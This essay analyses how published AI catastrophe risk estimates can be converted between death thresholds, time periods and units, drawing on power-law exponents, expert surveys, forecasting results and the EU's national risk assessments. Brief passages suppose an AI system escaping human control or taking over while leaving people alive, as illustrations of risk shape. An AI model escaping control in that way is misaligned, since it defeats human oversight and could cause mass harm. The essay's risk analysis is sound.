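An exceedance curve shows how often events kill at least N people, for every N. Safety engineers call it an F-N curve, with F for frequency. Seismologists draw a similar curve for ground shaking. For each level of shaking, they add up the annual rates at which each possible earthquake would produce stronger shaking. Someone estimating AI risk could do the same with deaths, adding the rates for cyberattacks, biological attacks and other routes at each threshold. Anyone with the curve can then read off the rate at 50, 1,000 or a million deaths without a conversion formula.

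Most AI estimates give one point on this curve, so a person converting them has to assume its shape. A common choice is a power law, in which the rate of events above N deaths falls in proportion to N^(−a). The exponent a describes how quickly large events become rare. To move from a threshold N₁ to a threshold N₂:

rate above N₂ = rate above N₁ × (N₁ / N₂)^a

Lowering the threshold from 1,000 deaths to 50 multiplies the rate by 20^a, which is about 4.5 if a is 0.5 and 20 if a is 1. The formula applies to rates, so a published probability must first be converted to a rate, and the result can be converted back to a probability at the end.

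*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from insurance that supports this kind of multiplication. In this model, catastrophes arrive at random and their sizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the rate above any threshold is the total rate times the share of events that exceed it. The paper also points out that nobody can specify the distribution without knowing something about what could go wrong.

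The exponent also determines which events account for most of the deaths. If a is 1, events that kill between 100 and 1,000 people cause as many expected deaths as events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. If a is 0.5, each tenfold range of event sizes accounts for about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. The largest possible disasters then account for most of the expected deaths, so the average depends on the maximum event size the curve includes.

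Regulators use the same formula to set limits, but their exponents express how much people dislike large accidents, not how often they happen, so they should not be used to convert estimates. The Dutch limit for installations such as chemical plants has an exponent of 2. It allows accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years. TU Delft calls this limit risk-averse because an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare.

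Small errors in the exponent a matter more when the thresholds are far apart. One of the first two states compared estimated a 1% chance over 30 years of an event that kills a million people, while the other expected an event that kills 50 about once a decade. Converting the first state's estimate from a million deaths to 50 multiplies the rate by about 141 if a is 0.5 and by 20,000 if a is 1. That gives one event every 21 years in the first case and nearly seven a year in the second. The other state's rate lies between these two results, so the conversion does not show which state is in more danger.

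### Published exponents for terrorism, epidemics and cyber losses

Researchers have measured *a* for several kinds of disaster, but they report it in different ways. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and found an exponent of 2.4 for those that killed at least ten people. Their exponent describes the frequency of attacks of exactly a given size. Subtracting 1 gives the exponent for attacks of at least that size, so *a* is 1.4. Using 2.4 in the formula to convert a rate from a threshold of 1,000 deaths to one of 50 would multiply it by more than 1,300 instead of 66.

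*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) reports a tail parameter of 1.62 for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. This parameter is the reciprocal of *a*, so *a* is about 0.62. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) gives *a* directly as 0.7, but for the number of people whose personal data an incident exposes.

| Type of event | a | What the figure covers | Increase in rate from 1,000 down to 50 |
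|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | 1.4 | At least 10 deaths | 66 times |
| International terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | 0.93 | At least 1 death | 16 times |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.62 | More than about 200,000 deaths | 6 times |
| Data breaches (Maillart and Sornette) | 0.7 | Identities lost, not deaths | 8 times |

The terrorism figure, which covers the range from 50 to 1,000 deaths, has the best data. Even so, two other curves fit the attacks about as well as a power law. Clauset and Woodard used all three to estimate the chance that the period would include at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001. The power law gave 30%, and the others gave 19% and 11%. The choice of curve alone could therefore change a conversion to a threshold of several thousand deaths by a factor of nearly three.

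The epidemic figure is much weaker for this purpose. Cirillo and Taleb left out epidemics with fewer than 1,000 deaths and fitted their curve only above about 200,000, so using it between 50 and 1,000 deaths applies it entirely outside the data. The result is also imprecise, because moving the tail parameter by one standard error in each direction changes the increase from about 4 times to about 15. To allow for unreliable historical records, Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and large epidemics remained very common relative to small ones. That test covers errors in the death tolls but not the choice of curve. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that curves on which extreme epidemics are much rarer could explain it equally well.

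Cyber losses have no single exponent. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) shows that the distribution of losses varied widely between types of incident. The average loss from a malicious data breach was about 47 times the median, so a few very expensive incidents account for much of the total. These studies do not show how often cyberattacks kill people. Most breaches kill nobody, and deaths do not rise in proportion to the number of identities exposed.

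There are good reasons to doubt that any of these exponents would hold for AI. The historical data come from attacks and outbreaks that did not involve AI, and AI could change the shape of the curve as well as its height. The exponent a will rise if models mostly help beginners carry out small attacks, because small events will become more common relative to large ones, and it will fall if models mostly help experts with biological weapons. Clauset and Woodard assume that the process producing attacks is stable, but they consider this unlikely in the long term because technology and politics change.

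In their data, the number of deadly attacks rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed close to 8%. This is reassuring because a conversion between thresholds needs only the shape of the curve, so it can still hold when the number of attacks changes a lot. But most of the increase came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where attackers used familiar weapons, so the result is little evidence of what a new kind of weapon would do.

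A national AI estimate also mixes several kinds of event, and even if each kind follows a power law, their combined rate does not when the exponents differ. In a hypothetical country, AI-assisted attacks that kill more than 50 people occur at a rate of 2% a year (a = 1.4), and AI-assisted outbreaks that do so occur at 0.2% a year (a = 0.6). Outbreaks make up 9% of the events above 50 deaths, about half of those above 1,000, and nearly all above a million. An analyst who fitted a single power law to the totals at 50 and 1,000 deaths and extended it to a million would get a rate about 30 times too low.

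Deaths from loss of control might not follow a smooth curve. An AI system that escaped human control might be caught early and kill nobody, or become impossible to stop and kill millions, with few outcomes in between. The rate of events above 50 deaths would then be almost the same as the rate above a million, and *a* would be close to zero.

### State A and State B on the same terms

In another example with the same two states, State A reports a 1% chance per model of an event that kills more than 50 people, and its companies release 12 models a year. State B reports a 1% chance per year of an event that kills more than 1,000. Both states count deaths in the same places and from the same routes, and State A's figure covers harm within a year of a model's release.

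A's figure becomes 11.4% a year if its models are independent. B's 1% a year is equivalent to a rate of 0.01005. If a is 0.5, multiplying that rate by 4.5 gives 0.045, or a 4.4% chance per year of an event with more than 50 deaths. If a is 1, multiplying it by 20 gives 0.201, or an 18% chance. A's risk is therefore more than twice B's if a is 0.5, but lower than B's if a is 1.

| a | Source of the exponent | B's annual risk of more than 50 deaths | State with the higher risk, if A's is 11.4% |
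|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Assumed | 4.4% | A |
| 0.62 | Epidemics | 6.2% | A |
| 0.93 | International terrorist attacks | 15% | B |
| 1 | Assumed | 18% | B |
| 1.4 | All terrorist attacks | 49% | B |

The ranking reverses when a is about 0.83. Published exponents are both above and below that value, so the evidence on past disasters is not enough to tell which state faces more risk. Converting A's figure to B's threshold instead would not help, because the conversion depends on the same exponent. A's chance of an event with more than 1,000 deaths would be 2.7% if a is 0.5 and 0.6% if a is 1, compared with 1% for B.

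Dependence between A's models can also reverse the ranking. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared cause, A's total falls to 6.3%, and the ranking changes when the exponent a is about 0.63, almost the same as the figure for epidemics. If all of A's risk comes from a single cause, its total is 1%, and B has the higher risk whatever the exponent.

These calculations treat B's 1% as exact. If the true figure is between 0.3% and 3%, and a is between 0.5 and 1.4, B's chance of an event with more than 50 deaths could be anywhere from 1.3% to 87%. That range is too wide to support a decision, but analysts should still publish it, because a single converted figure of 4.4% would look as reliable as the estimate it came from.

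Governments might also choose the assumptions that suit them. B looks safer with a low exponent, and A looks safer if its models fail together. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for a company's practice of picking whichever interpretation of probability puts it in a lower risk category, and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. The same rule would work here, with each state publishing its converted figure for a fixed set of exponents and degrees of dependence, including the ones that make it look worse.

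### When conversion fails

The formula for time assumes a constant rate, but AI models are improving quickly. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in none of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, released that April, completed it in six of ten. Hacking skill is only one part of the risk, but an annual rate estimated in February could easily have been out of date by May.

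If the rate changes from year to year, the expected number of events is the sum of the yearly rates rather than rT. A 10% chance over five years is 2.1% a year if the risk is constant. If the rate doubles every year, the same 10% means 0.3% in the first year and 5.3% in the fifth. Nobody can work out this year's risk from the five-year figure without knowing which pattern the estimators assumed. USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* describes constant-rate models as a reasonable basis for building codes and contrasts them with models in which the probability depends on the time since the last earthquake. Seismologists can use the record of past earthquakes to estimate how that probability changes, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record.

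An unknown fleet is just as serious a problem, because risk depends on how companies release their models as well as on how many there are. Anterola and colleagues multiply each model's expected harm by a factor for how the company releases it. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. With their illustrative numbers, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added cyber losses from one advanced model below $1 billion a year. They chose these factors themselves and want to replace them with values from audits. But if the true differences are nearly that large, a country with 12 public models and a country with 12 restricted ones should not use the same multiplier.

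Two estimators may also report different points in their ranges of uncertainty. A cautious regulator might publish an upper bound and a company its central estimate, and no formula can correct for this unless both publish the whole range. Estimates of zero are a worse problem, because they remain zero when converted to any other threshold or period. An analyst who relies only on past frequencies will put the risk of anything that has never happened at zero, but ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to about 30% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level.

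An estimate that counts events passing either a death threshold or a damage threshold can be impossible to convert. If a state reports a 1% annual chance of an event with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, its chance of an event with more than 50 deaths could be anything from zero to 1%. No exponent can narrow that range, because the estimate doesn't show how often each threshold is passed. Putting a money value on deaths does not supply that information. At the US Department of Transportation's $13.2 million per prevented death, a $1 billion theft of cryptocurrency equals about 76 deaths, even if nobody dies. Anterola and colleagues use such a value in their cyber estimates but count casualties for biological attacks, partly to avoid a conversion that people could dispute.

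Expected losses cannot be converted into event rates either. An expected loss of $2 billion a year could come from one $100 billion disaster every 50 years or from two million $1,000 frauds every year. Only the disaster would exceed a per-incident threshold of $1 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the added cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues calculate comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. They therefore warn that crossing $1 billion in expected annual harm is different from meeting California's test, which applies to a single incident.

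State B could avoid the largest of these problems by also asking its estimators for the probability of an event that kills more than 50 people. Their answer would also be uncertain, and they might be no better at judging small disasters than large ones. But they know which attacks and accidents they had in mind, whereas an outsider converting their estimate has only that number and an exponent borrowed from epidemics or terrorism. Agreeing on the definition before anyone estimates is therefore safer than converting the figures afterwards.

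## Published AI risk estimates restated in common terms

In June 2026, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published a survey of 272 experts. The experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. That conversion is valid only if the experts were picturing a single event, and their written comments show that some were not. Other published estimates are hard to restate for reasons such as a missing end date or a different kind of average.

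### The MIT and Queensland survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

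For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", which the researchers deliberately defined only vaguely as cost-effective efforts. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points experts gave to the catastrophic level. This table shows the five risks that experts considered most severe, with annual rates that assume the risk is the same every year.

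| Risk | Business as usual, five years | Per year | With mitigations, five years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 2.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 4.7% | 12% | 2.6% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 4.0% | 11% | 2.3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 1.5% |
| False information | 12.8% | 2.7% | 5–10% | 1.0–2.1% |

A government cannot add the 24 figures to get a total risk. Even if 18 of them were 10% and the other six were 5%, they would sum to 210%. If the risks were independent, those figures would imply an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe. If all 24 answers were about a single disaster, the total would be no higher than the largest figure, 21.5%. The researchers did not ask about the total, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for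 the study, warns against aggregating the figures.

The categories also overlap. The researchers note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of other disasters on the list. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, reasoning that it leads to unsafe deployment and racing between developers, which then cause the damage.

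### A million deaths or $100 billion

The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has published online, covers ten kinds of harm. A million deaths and $100 billion in losses were only examples of its top level, catastrophe. A risk could also reach that level through a total surveillance state, global democratic collapse or the failure of infrastructure across a continent. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the one that reached the highest level.

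Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down, but many readers would take the opening as a forecast of mass death. The survey's figure for dangerous capabilities is the chance that at least one of the ten harms reaches the top level. Experts did not divide their points by type of harm, so the part of that chance that involves a million deaths could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 21.5%.

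Some of them were clearly thinking about money. One wrote that AI-related cyberattacks already far exceed the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", apparently after dividing $100 billion by five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in an otherwise flourishing society.

Both experts were adding up losses from many separate harms, which California's "single incident" rule would not allow. Adding up losses this way makes the monetary threshold easy to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a summary of a 2026 survey of experts and forecasters, puts losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI at nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that rate, losses would total about $105 billion over five years. Anyone who used this method and attributed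 most cybercrime to AI should have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%.

The conversion to an annual rate fails on this reading too, because a loss that takes five years to reach $100 billion has no meaningful chance of reaching it in one. The 2.1% annual figure is valid for experts who pictured a single disaster, but the published averages combine their answers with those of experts who did not.

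No one can restate the results at California's threshold either, because 50 deaths falls inside the survey's third level (1 to 99 casualties) and $1 billion falls inside its fourth ($100 million to $10 billion). No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the bottom of the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the gap to avoid adding a sixth level.

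### Whether 10% is above accepted limits

The researchers argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. MIT's press release, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the claim, and in it Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation.

Koessler and colleagues cite limits of one in a million per year or stricter for an accident that kills 1,000 people. An AI risk of 2.1% a year would be 21,000 times the loosest of these limits. But this comparison mixes units, because safety limits mostly apply to one plant, one dam or one kind of activity, while the survey covers AI use worldwide. Both frameworks the paper cites are American dam safety guidelines.

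Nuclear power is a fairer comparison because the number of reactors in the world is known, at roughly 440. If each just met the American limit of one large radioactive release per million reactor-years, the chance of such a release somewhere in the world would be 0.044% a year. The AI figure is about 48 times as high. A large release could also meet the survey's monetary threshold, since the Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion.

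The researchers' conclusion therefore holds for very expensive events if the experts' averages are about right and refer to single disasters, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from the raw numbers. The conclusion does not hold against the American nuclear limit for core damage. That limit, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, would allow 4.4% a year across the same reactors, more than twice the AI figure, although core damage can leave the public almost unharmed. There is no AI figure to compare for a million deaths, and the survey has no equivalent of aviation's limit per flight-hour.

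The averages may also be too high. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

### Forecasts of 50 deaths and of 800 million

The Forecasting Research Institute questions both specialists and superforecasters. Its 2022 tournament, in which the two groups tried to persuade each other, produced an estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, or about 0.04% a year if the risk is constant. That estimate predates most of the current generation of AI. In its survey from May and June 2026, the institute asked about two events of very different sizes.

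The smaller event was an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Over about 24.5 years, those chances are equivalent to annual rates of 3.9%, 4.9% and 1.8%.

The assumption of a constant rate can be tested here, which is rarely possible. Experts also said that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. A constant rate of 3.9% a year would reach those probabilities in late 2030 and at the end of 2035, so it fits the answers well.

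The death threshold is almost the same as California's, but the money threshold is 100 times higher and injuries do not count. The 3.9% estimate is therefore roughly a minimum for events that meet California's severity thresholds, before applying the law's conditions on what the model did.

The larger event was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (about 820 million people today) within five years. The institute asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

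These forecasts have three end dates, so they can be converted to a separate annual rate for each interval. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted pandemic forecasts from the 2022 tournament in the same way.

| Period | Slow AI progress, per year | Rapid AI progress, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
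| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

With rapid progress, the annual risk is about the same over the next few years as over the following two decades, and then it halves. The institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk roughly five times. That is true of the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 forecasts differ by a factor of more than 12.

The two events also allow a rough check on conversions between death thresholds. The experts' average annual rate up to 2050 is about 96 times lower for 820 million deaths than for 50 deaths if progress is slow, and about 19 times lower if it is rapid. A power law through those points would have an exponent between 0.18 and 0.27, much lower than the 0.62 to 1.4 found for past epidemics and terrorist attacks. Converting the 50-death forecast to 820 million deaths with the exponent for epidemics would give a rate at least 300 times lower than the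 experts' own.

The check is imperfect because the first question includes a monetary criterion and only the second specifies how fast AI progresses, but those differences alone can't explain a 300-fold gap. The experts seem to believe that AI disasters are far more likely to become enormous than past disasters were, perhaps because a loss of control might have few intermediate outcomes. They may be wrong, since people find it hard to judge very small probabilities.

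### AI-enabled epidemics

Two studies of biological risk already give annual figures, so they need no conversion to a common time period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

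Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. A government that quoted the 0.3% now would be using a forecast for a world with weaker AI. But the 1.5% may not be right either, because the risk depends on safeguards. In a related scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

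These figures are all for total risk, including attacks and accidents in which AI plays no part. Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% gives an increase of 1.2 percentage points from that one capability, not counting any help from AI that experts had already included in the 0.3%.

Raising the death threshold to a million is more defensible here than for most AI estimates, because Cirillo and Taleb fitted their epidemic curve to outbreaks of about this size. With their exponent, a 1.5% annual risk of more than 100,000 deaths becomes a risk of about 0.4% for more than a million, or 0.2% to 0.5% if the exponent is off by one standard error. The MIT and Queensland survey's figure for weapons and cyberattacks, 4.7% a year, is about 13 times the central value. However, it also covers hacking, autonomous weapons and purely financial losses, so the gap does not show that its experts were more worried about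 epidemics.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The report equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

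The $100 billion in that report is an average annual loss, with each death counted as about $8 million, and the actual loss would be zero in most years. The figure is easy to confuse with the threshold in the MIT and Queensland survey.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The third repeated the first but added a limit of 100 years.

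The share of respondents who gave more than 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the first question. The question with the 51.4% share must have had a median of at least 10%, because more than half of its respondents gave at least that probability. It was therefore the second or third question, both of which describe a narrower event than the first. Giving the narrower event a higher median probability is impossible to justify if the groups held similar views.

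The wording probably affected what people imagined. A question that mentions losing control suggests how the outcome could happen, and people tend to find an outcome more likely when they can picture how it would come about. Whatever the reason, the difference between 5% and 10% in this survey is weak evidence of how dangerous researchers think AI is.

The first question has no end date, so its 5% has no single annual equivalent. It would be 0.17% a year for a respondent thinking of the next 30 years and 0.05% for one thinking of a century. The choice of average affects the estimate more than the wording does. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The MIT and Queensland survey reports means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so comparing them directly will tend to make the MIT and Queensland respondents look more worried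 than they are.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports a mean of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that answered an adapted version of the first question. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the question added a remark about AI development being unimpeded, and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed since the original question was asked. Nobody can tell how much each of these affected the mean.

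### Forecasting websites and groups

The MIT and Queensland researchers say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on the website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) lists what appears to be the same question among its related questions, with a 40% probability of such an event before 2032.

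That question requires one-thousandth as many deaths as the survey but twice the financial loss. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post, it also requires an AI malfunction and excludes disasters that people order or cause through negligence. Most misuse would not count. Because the two figures describe such different events, they could be close by coincidence, so their agreement is weak support for either.

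The annual rate is uncertain because it depends on when forecasters gave the 40% estimate. It would be 6.4% a year if they gave it at the start of 2024 and 9.3% if they gave it in the middle of 2026.

The forum post also combines such figures incorrectly. It subtracts an earlier 25% estimate for the larger event from an 80% chance of a disaster with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and concludes that a disaster between the two sizes has a 55% chance. But 55% is the chance that a smaller disaster happens and no larger one does. If smaller and larger disasters are independent, the chance of at least one disaster between the two sizes is about 73%.

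Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave answers of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% for AI, which the group aggregated to 9.7%. Their comments suggest that they meant a million deaths within ten years, so 9.7% would be about 1% a year. The mean of the six answers is 17.3% and the median is 13%, so the averaging method alone can change the result by nearly a factor of two.

### What a company means by "low" risk

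The EU's code of practice lets a company rate a risk with a word such as "moderate". If a company rates the catastrophic risk from its new model as "low", the word might refer to the probability of harm, to probability and severity together, or to a comparison with the company's previous model. In the last case the rating has no unit, because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

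Even if "low" refers to probability, it covers a wide range. Many people would use it for both a 0.3% annual chance of a deadly epidemic and a 0.12% chance of human extinction by 2100, though the epidemic is nearly 200 times as likely in any given year.

A risk that a developer rates "low" for one model may be fairly high for a country. If ten developers each used "low" to mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over five years would be 4.9%. That is close to the top of the band that the UK's risk register scores 3 out of 5 for likelihood. A government can use a "low" rating only if the developer also publishes the event and period it covers and the range of probabilities it stands for.

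### Separating definitions from disagreement

The clearest evidence of real disagreement comes from people who answered the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants discussed the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. The groups shared a definition and discussed the question at length but still differed by a factor of more than 160, so better definitions would not have brought them together. Samotsvety's members also differed by a factor of 40, presumably over the same event.

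The definition can still hide some agreement. An AI takeover that left the economy growing and millions of people alive would not count as a collapse, so a sceptic about extinction might still be quite worried about losing control of AI.

The gap between the MIT and Queensland survey and the institute's 2026 survey is much harder to explain. Any single event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion also meets the institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so people with the same views should give the institute's event at least as high a probability. Yet the institute's experts put it at about 16% by 2031, if their medians can be multiplied, while the MIT and Queensland panel gave 21.5% by 2030 to just one of its 24 risks.

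Part of the gap must come from the surveys' methods, since the MIT and Queensland survey reported means, included harms such as mass surveillance, assumed no new safeguards and let some experts add up losses over five years. Its panel may also be more worried than the other panel. The published averages do not show how much of the gap each factor explains. Asking both panels for the probability of a single event with more than a million deaths would resolve most of that uncertainty.

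The 2022 tournament raises the same difficulty. The MIT and Queensland researchers point out that earlier tournaments put the risk of an event with 800 million deaths at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Spread over about eight years, 0.35% is around 0.04% a year, less than a hundredth of their own figure for dangerous capabilities. With an exponent of 0.7, close to what past epidemics suggest, the difference in death thresholds would explain the whole gap. But with the exponents implied by the institute's 2026 survey, the thresholds explain a factor of only three to six, and most of the gap would come from other differences between the surveys or from real disagreement.

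The annual rates in this table assume a constant risk over the period stated.

| Estimate | Event | Unit and horizon | Original figure | Annual rate | What could not be restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dangerous capabilities | Any of ten harms, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | One risk worldwide, five years | 21.5% | 4.8%, if a single event | Deaths alone; total for 24 risks; California's threshold |
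| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | All AI, to 2050 | 62% | 3.9% | Deaths alone; injuries |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, larger event | Over 10% of people die within five years | All AI, to 2050 | 1% slow, 5% rapid | 0.04% slow, 0.21% rapid | One figure covering all speeds of AI progress |
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | All AI, to 2100 | About 3% | 0.04% | Which decades are most dangerous |
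| Forecasting Research Institute, adversarial collaboration | Extinction or permanent collapse | All AI, to 2100 | 20% and 0.12% | 0.3% and 0.002% | Takeovers that leave many people alive |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemics | Over 100,000 deaths, human-caused | Total risk in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with stronger AI | Unchanged; 1.5% becomes about 0.4% above 1 million deaths | Share of the 0.3% due to AI |
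| GovAI | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | Total risk, one year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with stronger AI | Unchanged | Attacks by groups or states |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first question | Extinction or severe disempowerment | All AI, no end date | Median 5% | None | Any annual rate; extinction alone |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | All AI, before 2032 | 40% | 6.4–9.3% | Misuse; exact rate without the forecast's date |
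| Samotsvety | Apparently 1 million deaths | All AI, apparently ten years | 9.7% | About 1% | A firm rate without the exact definition |
| Company rating, hypothetical | Not stated | One model, no period | "Low" | None | Everything |

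## Writing a common specification and testing it

The European Union has tried since 2009 to make its members' disaster risk assessments comparable, with limited success. Governments drafting a common specification for AI would have far less data, so they should know where the EU's effort went wrong.

### The EU's national risk assessments

*National disaster risk assessments in Europe* (Pursiainen and Rød, 2021) traces the effort to a short passage in a European Commission policy paper. The Commission wrote that countries used such different methods that nobody had an overall picture of the risks facing the EU. It published non-binding guidelines in 2010, and its first overview, in 2014, drew on 18 countries' assessments. A binding decision in 2013 required every member to send a summary every three years, leaving out sensitive information, and the next overview covered 31 countries.

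The guidelines recommended plotting risks on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. Many countries did so, but they defined the levels differently, so a likelihood of 4 in one country could not be compared with a 4 in another. *Risk assessment methodologies for critical infrastructure protection. Part II* (Theocharidou and Giannopoulos, 2015) found that countries had used different likelihood and impact scales, periods, terms and scenarios. Estonia and Greece gave the probability of an event within one year, and six other countries gave frequencies over various periods. Several used only labels from "very low" to "very high".

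Countries also disagreed about what counted as a hazard. Seven listed the loss of critical infrastructure as a separate hazard, although floods and cyberattacks can cause it, so the same blackout could appear twice.

Pursiainen and Rød examined how comparable the assessments had become. They found only eight of the 31 in public sources: those of Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and the UK. They checked how each country defined risk, what it thought an assessment involved and which methods it used. They then scored each item against the Commission's guidelines and the international risk management standard, ISO 31000, on a four-step scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved".

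No country fully achieved any item. Pursiainen and Rød acknowledge that the scoring was subjective, and they suspect that the published assessments are better than average. They scored the UK on its public register because its full assessment is classified. The UK's low marks for method may therefore partly reflect secrecy.

Denmark, Finland and Sweden described their risks in words. The Netherlands, Norway, Poland and the UK used scales that were partly numerical, and only Italy gave purely numerical results. Italy's assessment covered natural hazards such as earthquakes and floods, which have long historical records, so it provides little evidence that a state could give purely numerical results for deliberate attacks or AI.

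Pursiainen and Rød concluded that national risk assessments varied too much in quality and method for a sound comparison between countries. One official who prepared a national assessment told them that ISO 31000 was designed for organisations and did not suit a whole country.

Countries most often skipped the step of judging whether a risk was acceptable. Only one country used formal acceptance levels. Swedish officials thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to set them, and Norway left the judgement to individual ministries. The Commission dropped this step from its 2019 guidelines because of its "political nature". That was probably wise, and an AI specification should leave the step out too, because governments may agree on how to measure risk even if they cannot agree on how much to accept.

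The results have improved only slightly since then. The European Commission's *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025) reviews the reports for 2023, which 32 of 37 countries submitted. Nearly a third of them did not provide adequate summaries, and some just sent links to national documents. About 60% fully followed the 2019 guidelines, more than in the previous round. Countries that used the guidelines gave more complete information, but the guidelines may not be the reason, since conscientious governments would probably do both anyway.

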